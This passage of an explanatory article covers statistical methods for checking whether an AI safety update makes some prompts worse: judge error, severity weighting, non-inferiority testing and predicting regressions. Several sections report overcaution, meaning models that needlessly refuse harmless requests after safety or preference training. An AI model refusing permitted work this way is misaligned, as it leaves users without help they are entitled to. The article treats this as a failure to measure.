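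Changed items also give a distorted estimate of the judge's accuracy. In the original worked example, about 13.6 of the changed prompts are truly unsafe for both models. The judge flagged the new model's output on only 2.8 of these, which suggests a sensitivity of 21% instead of the true 70%. For the old model, the same calculation gives 79% instead of 90%. An item counts as changed only if the judge graded the two outputs differently, so changed items contain a disproportionate share of its mistakes.

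The "safe for both" cell usually needs the largest sample. If the developer regrades 30 of its 150 items and finds one unsafe output from the new model, the best estimate for the whole cell is five, but the exact 95% interval runs from almost none to about 26. Uncertainty that large could outweigh a net gain of 12 prompts.

### A coherence score for each item

Hand-grading shows whether an output is harmful, but an output graded safe may not be a sensible answer. Researchers at the National Research Council Canada recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. They calculated it with GPT-2, an older model, and found that Llama Guard's harmfulness scores tended to rise with perplexity.

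Perplexity takes little compute, but it can miss fluent text that is unrelated to the prompt. The developer can therefore add a second yes-or-no grade for whether the output is readable and responds to the request, counting a clear refusal as a response. Suppose a method fixes 26 of 200 prompts and makes 14 newly fail, but nine of the 26 "safe" outputs are gibberish. Only 17 prompts then gained a proper safe answer, so the net gain is 3 prompts instead of 12. The nine gibberish outputs belong in a separate category, because dropping them would hide the damage.

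The developer can also pair each harmful request with a harmless one that needs the same skill, such as a request for a phishing email with one for an ordinary customer reminder. If the new model can no longer write the reminder, its failure to write the phishing email may reflect lost ability rather than better judgement. For a model trained to answer in one fixed format, the researchers suggest putting the safety prompts into that format. A model that answers only with letters would get harmful requests as multiple-choice questions, where a letter is a meaningful answer.

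## Gains and losses that cancel, and whether they matter

Grading errors can create false gains and losses, but real ones can also cancel, leaving the average almost unchanged. The strongest evidence comes from research on social bias. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) gave the same prompts to ten language models and five compressed versions of each. Compression isn't a safety method, but models can be compared before and after it in the same way.

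The researchers combined 13 datasets with about 85,000 questions. Nine offer a fixed choice of answers. BBQ, for example, includes questions about people that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. For these nine datasets, the researchers took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, which requires no random sampling or judge. The other four datasets require free-text answers, which Llama Guard 3 graded as biased or unbiased.

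They then compared the aggregate bias scores for each dataset and, where possible, for each social category, such as age or religion. Using a permutation test similar to the sign-flip test, and correcting for the number of tests, they found that 11.4% of the aggregate changes were significant.

Many individual responses changed even where the aggregate didn't change significantly. On FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations, 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. On BBQ and on IAT, a word-association test, 13% to 14% of responses changed.

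The 21% may be too high because it depends on Llama Guard. A graduate student regraded 400 responses from three other free-text datasets without seeing Llama Guard's grades, and confirmed only 64% of the flips based on its grades. On two of those datasets the student confirmed between 40% and 55%, and Hua and colleagues suggest roughly halving the flip rates there. The check didn't cover FMT10K. Some flips may also be chance changes, which occur in free text even at temperature zero. The BBQ and IAT figures are more reliable because they don't depend on a judge.

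A change that isn't statistically significant can still be real. FMT10K has 1,655 conversations in six social categories, or about 276 per category. With churn of 21%, the standard error of the average change is √(0.21/276), or 2.8 points, so a real shift of five points could easily be mistaken for no change.

Some of the cancelling comes from how the scores work. The BBQ score multiplies two numbers: how often the model picks a person instead of saying that nobody can tell, and how far its picks lean towards the stereotype. A model that always says nobody can tell scores zero, but so does a model that always picks someone and follows the stereotype half the time, even though the second model gets every question wrong.

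The changes also affected social groups differently. Across all the compressed models, the share of biased BBQ responses fell by 1.1 points for short people and rose by 1.6 for men. In the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 for men. The largest shifts in the paper were a rise of 18.6 points for men and a fall of 14.1 for short people. The introduction describes these as changes within the same model, but the rise occurred in a compressed Qwen 2.5 0.5B and the fall in a compressed Qwen 2.5 14B. They are also the most extreme results from many combinations of group and model, so chance probably exaggerates them.

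Responses that the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. To test whether uncertainty causes the changes, the researchers trained one copy of a small model to be more certain and another to be less certain, then compressed both. More answers changed in the less certain copy.

### Losses from preference training

Training on people's preferences is much closer to a safety method, and researchers had found losses there two years earlier. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after two common forms of this training, PPO and DPO. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new answer for 56.0% of prompts after PPO and the old answer for 24.1%. After DPO, the figures were 50.0% and 32.2%.

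The answers counted as worse in these figures aren't necessarily unsafe. Some of the losses were needless refusals. The model answered "What are the toughest questions in the world?" with a list of examples before training, but avoided a direct answer afterward.

FlipGuard adds a term to the training objective that pulls the new model back towards the better answer only where it seems to be doing worse than the old one. With PPO on the same dataset, it reduced the share of worse answers from 24.1% to 20.5% and hardly changed the share of better ones. With DPO, it reduced the share of worse answers from 32.2% to 28.3%, but the share of better ones also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%, so protecting old behaviour can also reduce the improvement.

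### The case for looking only at the average

A developer could reasonably ask why any of this matters if the average improves. Suppose the test prompts are a random sample of real requests, every unsafe output does the same amount of harm H, and all users draw their requests from the same mix. If users send M requests, then

expected harm = M × H × average unsafe rate

The formula doesn't include how the change varies between prompts. With a million harmful requests, a fall in the unsafe rate from 20% to 14% prevents 60,000 unsafe outputs, whether all prompts improve equally, a few account for most of the gain, or some improve while others get worse. A developer who rejected the method because 15 of 200 prompts got worse would allow 60,000 more unsafe outputs in order to keep the unsafe rate from rising on those 15 kinds of request.

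Medical statisticians have had a similar dispute about whether "do no harm" refers to individual patients or to the average. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend the average with an invented example of three options for treating tuberculosis, all with the same average outcome on the paper's six-step scale. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who always switched to the option that helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment.

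The same can happen with safety tests that grade harm on a scale. In the table below, 3 is the most harmful grade.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three prompts improve from version A to B, two improve from B to C, and two improve from C back to A. A developer who counted only how many prompts improved could approve every update and end up back at A, while the average grade stayed at 2 throughout. Yes-or-no grades can't produce such a cycle, because the number of fixed items minus the number of newly failing ones always equals the fall in the total number of unsafe outputs.

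*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that looking at individual patients detects harm in exactly the same cases as looking at the average. This depends on each patient receiving only one treatment, which means a trial with a yes-or-no outcome can prove that a treatment harmed someone only if the average got worse. A developer who runs both models on every prompt can detect losses on individual prompts even when the average doesn't get worse.

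### Where the assumptions fail

The mix of test prompts rarely matches real use, because designers decide how many prompts to write on each topic. In the mixed result, 30 prompts improve and 15 get worse by the same amount. If users send each of the 15 more than twice as often as each of the 30, the new model produces more unsafe outputs than the old one. With an even gain, no prompt gets worse, so the new model is at least as safe whatever mix of these prompts users send.

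Unsafe outputs also differ in how much harm they do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on an OpenAI training method, grades unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm. The method trains a model to give as much safe help as it can instead of simply refusing. Models trained this way had a smaller share of moderate or high-harm failures than models trained to refuse. But the comparison covers only unsafe responses, so each model's figures may come from different prompts. A model that kept all its severe failures and added many trivial ones would also have a smaller share of severe failures. Counting severe failures as a share of all prompts avoids this problem.

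Harm also depends on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the severity of possible harm separately from how likely it is for a particular user. For example, advice to take on a large debt is far more dangerous to someone with no income. A test that leaves out details about the user can't capture this difference.

Attackers don't choose prompts at random. In the mixed result, the weakest prompts have an unsafe rate of 0.9 both before and after the change, so an attacker who finds them is no worse off with the new model. If the weak prompts give the same kind of help in both models, the attacker is no better off either. But if the old model was weak on fraud and the new one is weak on explosives, the attacker can now get help with explosives. Developers should therefore compare the two models' highest unsafe rates within each kind of harm.

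Losses may also be concentrated in one topic or group of users. If the 15 prompts that got worse are among 20 about the same topic, and the other five don't change, the unsafe rate for that topic rises by 75 points while the overall rate falls by six. Statistics can't settle whether the gains elsewhere justify this loss, but the developer has to know about the trade-off to decide.

Finally, people rely on behaviour that used to be safe. A company may have tested the old model, found that it always refused certain requests, and built its own filter only for the rest. If the new model answers some of those requests, the filter won't catch them. Zhu and colleagues warn that losses after updates reduce users' trust, though they don't measure this. The company could test the new model before switching, but it would know where to look only if the developer published which kinds of request the new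 model handles worse.

### Whether one changed prompt means anything

Someone who defends using the average can accept many of these points and still object that a changed result on one prompt may mean nothing outside the test. A different sample would contain other prompts, and rewording the prompt slightly might reverse the result. The findings on uncertainty support this objection. If the old model was close to switching between two answers, it did not have a reliable safe answer to lose.

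Uncertainty doesn't explain all the losses. Sheng and Lu tested how well the old model's confidence predicted which of its correct answers the new model would get wrong. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that the old model was less confident in a randomly chosen lost answer than in a randomly chosen kept one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five updates within the same model families, AUROC was 0.74 to 0.84 on a multiple-choice exam, but only 0.55 to 0.70 on hard maths problems and 0.44 to 0.64 on a small set of coding problems. The old model had therefore been fairly confident about many of the maths and coding answers that were lost.

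The developer can also test the objection by writing ten new versions of each newly failing prompt and running both models on them. If the new model does no worse than the old one on these versions, the original result probably came from the prompt's exact wording or from chance. If it does clearly worse, the loss extends to similar requests, and users will encounter it even if nobody sends the exact test prompt.

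### Weighting by severity

The simplest way to include severity is to give each unsafe output a weight before averaging. The result is still an average, so it can't lead to the circles that Sawant and Stensrud describe.

In the earlier example, 26 of the 200 prompts were fixed and 14 newly failed, so the ordinary average favours the method. Suppose a judge also grades severity, and before the test the developer chose weights of 1 for low, 4 for moderate and 20 for high. Another 14 prompts are unsafe for both models, and their severity stays the same.

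| Severity | Weight | Fixed | Newly failing | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 20 | 4 | +16 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| High | 20 | 1 | 5 | −80 |
| Total | – | 26 | 14 | −64 |

The severity-weighted total gets worse by 64, so the method should be rejected by that measure. Most of the improvements are on outputs that did little harm, while five of the new failures are severe.

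People will disagree about the weights, so it helps to calculate where the decision would change. Here the moderate outputs cancel, which leaves a net change of 16 fewer low-severity outputs and four more high-severity ones. The method makes things worse if a high-severity output is more than four times as bad as a low-severity one. A developer who can defend a smaller ratio can still approve it. If the low-severity outputs are mild insults and the high-severity ones are working instructions for a weapon, the ratio is clearly larger than four.

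Only six high-severity prompts changed: five got worse and one improved. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.22, which is weak evidence that the method increases severe failures. The developer should draw more outputs for those prompts and write similar ones before reaching a firm conclusion. Until then, it makes sense to keep the old model, because nobody has shown that the new one is safer on high-severity prompts.

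### Setting limits before the test

A developer can also set a limit on newly failing items, with a stricter one for severe harm. Some items will newly fail by chance, so the limit should apply only to failures in excess of those that appear when the old model is run a second time. Checking the limit also requires enough prompts. If none of 20 prompts on a topic newly fails, the true share could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence bound). Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no new failures.

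Small losses can add up over several releases. If a rule allows each update to newly fail up to 2% of prompts, ten updates could turn up to 20% of prompts from safe to unsafe without breaking it. Comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would reveal the accumulated loss.

For averages within a topic, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any worsening stays below a chosen margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a short recipe in which the researcher sets the margin, the largest acceptable loss, before seeing the data, calculates a confidence interval for the change, and claims non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The margin should have a practical basis, such as a service agreement. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a formal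 version for two models tested on the same data.

Requiring proof that a new model's performance loss is within a limit is different from checking whether the model is significantly worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calculates the difference for a model that is really 20 points worse, with a limit of 5 points and a standard error of 10 points. A developer who releases the model unless the test proves that the loss exceeds the limit would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a developer who requires proof that the loss is within the limit. Noisy data make the first rule easier to pass and the second one harder.

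Testing more topics makes the first rule, which is based on detecting harm, even weaker. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model tested on 32 groups of 512 examples, with one group's loss 0.2 points over the limit. The first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials, because correcting for 32 tests made the loss harder to prove. The non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. Most of the first rule's releases would have done little extra damage, since the loss was so close to the limit. The example with a 20-point loss is a better reason to avoid that rule.

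Their procedure has these steps.

1. Keep an exact copy of the old model. Fix the topics, the scores and the margins.
2. Use one set of data to develop and compare candidate models, and choose one.
3. Run the old model and the chosen candidate on a separate set of prompts.
4. Release the candidate only if it passes the non-inferiority test on every topic. Otherwise keep the old model.
5. Use new data for another attempt after a failure, unless the original plan included further rounds.

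The separate data matter if a developer tries many versions, such as a steering vector at different strengths. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates that were all slightly over the limit. When they reused the same data for every candidate without correcting for the number of candidates, at least one harmful candidate passed in 97.5% of trials. With the correction, this fell to 3.0%.

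This protection requires a lot of data. Suppose a topic's true average hasn't changed, its churn is 20% and the margin is 5 points. With a one-sided 5% test, the developer needs about 490 prompts for an 80% chance of passing. If ten such topics have independent results, the chance that all ten pass is about 11%. Raising it to 80% takes about 1,070 prompts per topic. Zhang and colleagues' tests on digit recognition had too little data to approve any new model, so the procedure kept the old one every time, even when average accuracy had improved.

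### Harmful and harmless prompts on separate plots

A method can reduce unsafe outputs simply by making the model refuse more. A safety test therefore needs harmless prompts too. The developer should make one plot of unsafe rates on the harmful prompts and another of needless refusal rates on the harmless ones. If the new model refuses everything, all the points on the first plot fall to the bottom and all the points on the second rise to the top.

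Counting unsafe outputs and needless refusals together can hide a rise in needless refusals. Suppose the developer adds 50 harmless prompts to the 200 harmful ones. The method still fixes 26 harmful prompts and makes 14 newly fail, but the new model also refuses nine harmless prompts that the old one answered, and answers one that the old one refused. Total failures fall by four, or 1.6 percentage points of all 250 prompts, but needless refusals rise by eight, or 16 percentage points of the harmless prompts. The evidence for that rise (p = 0.02) is stronger than the evidence for the fall in unsafe outputs (p = 0.08).

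A non-inferiority test suits the harmless prompts. The developer doesn't expect the method to reduce needless refusals and only needs to show that they haven't risen by more than the margin.

The response to each harmless prompt should get two grades, one for refusal and one for safety. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, compared the severity of prompts and responses. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. In some of that 3%, the prompt was harmless and the model added harmful details that nobody had asked for. A test that checked harmless prompts only for refusals would miss these cases. Some of the safe responses were generic refusals with little relevance to the request.

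### Predicting which answers will become wrong

If developers could predict which requests an update will make worse, they could send those to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested this in August 2026, but for correctness rather than safety. They studied six pairs of old and new models on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, maths and code. They treated one pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was much stronger.

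When Mistral 7B moved from version 0.2 to 0.3, accuracy on a set of hard maths problems rose by 1.8 points, yet the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems (55%) that the old one had solved. Luck may account for some of these losses, because the old version solved few of the problems and each version answered each problem only once.

The researchers compared several warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and measures of how differently the two models rated the same text. One such measure was how much more probability the new model assigned to its own answer than the old model did. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On code and harder maths, the comparisons between models more often added useful information. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

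Prediction is much harder in real use, where nobody knows whether the old model's answer was right. On the multiple-choice exam, the new model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on questions that the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. This is probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model.

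| Update and task | Lost answers caught by comparing the models | Lost answers caught by the new model's confidence | Accuracy change when using the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school maths | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, code | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, code | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma trial showed a clear overall gain, and that test has just 164 problems. The warning signs caught five of the 17 lost answers, for a net gain of about three problems. In the other two trials, sending requests to the old model lost at least as many of the new model's correct answers as it recovered. The researchers chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a developer would need to test them on new data.

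Applying this to safety would bring further problems. The old model still has the weaknesses that the safety method was meant to remove, so an attacker who learned what triggers the switch to it could exploit them. Comparing the two models also means running both on the same text, which adds computation to each request. For now, the warning signs are more useful before release, when a developer can use them to choose which prompts to test with more outputs.
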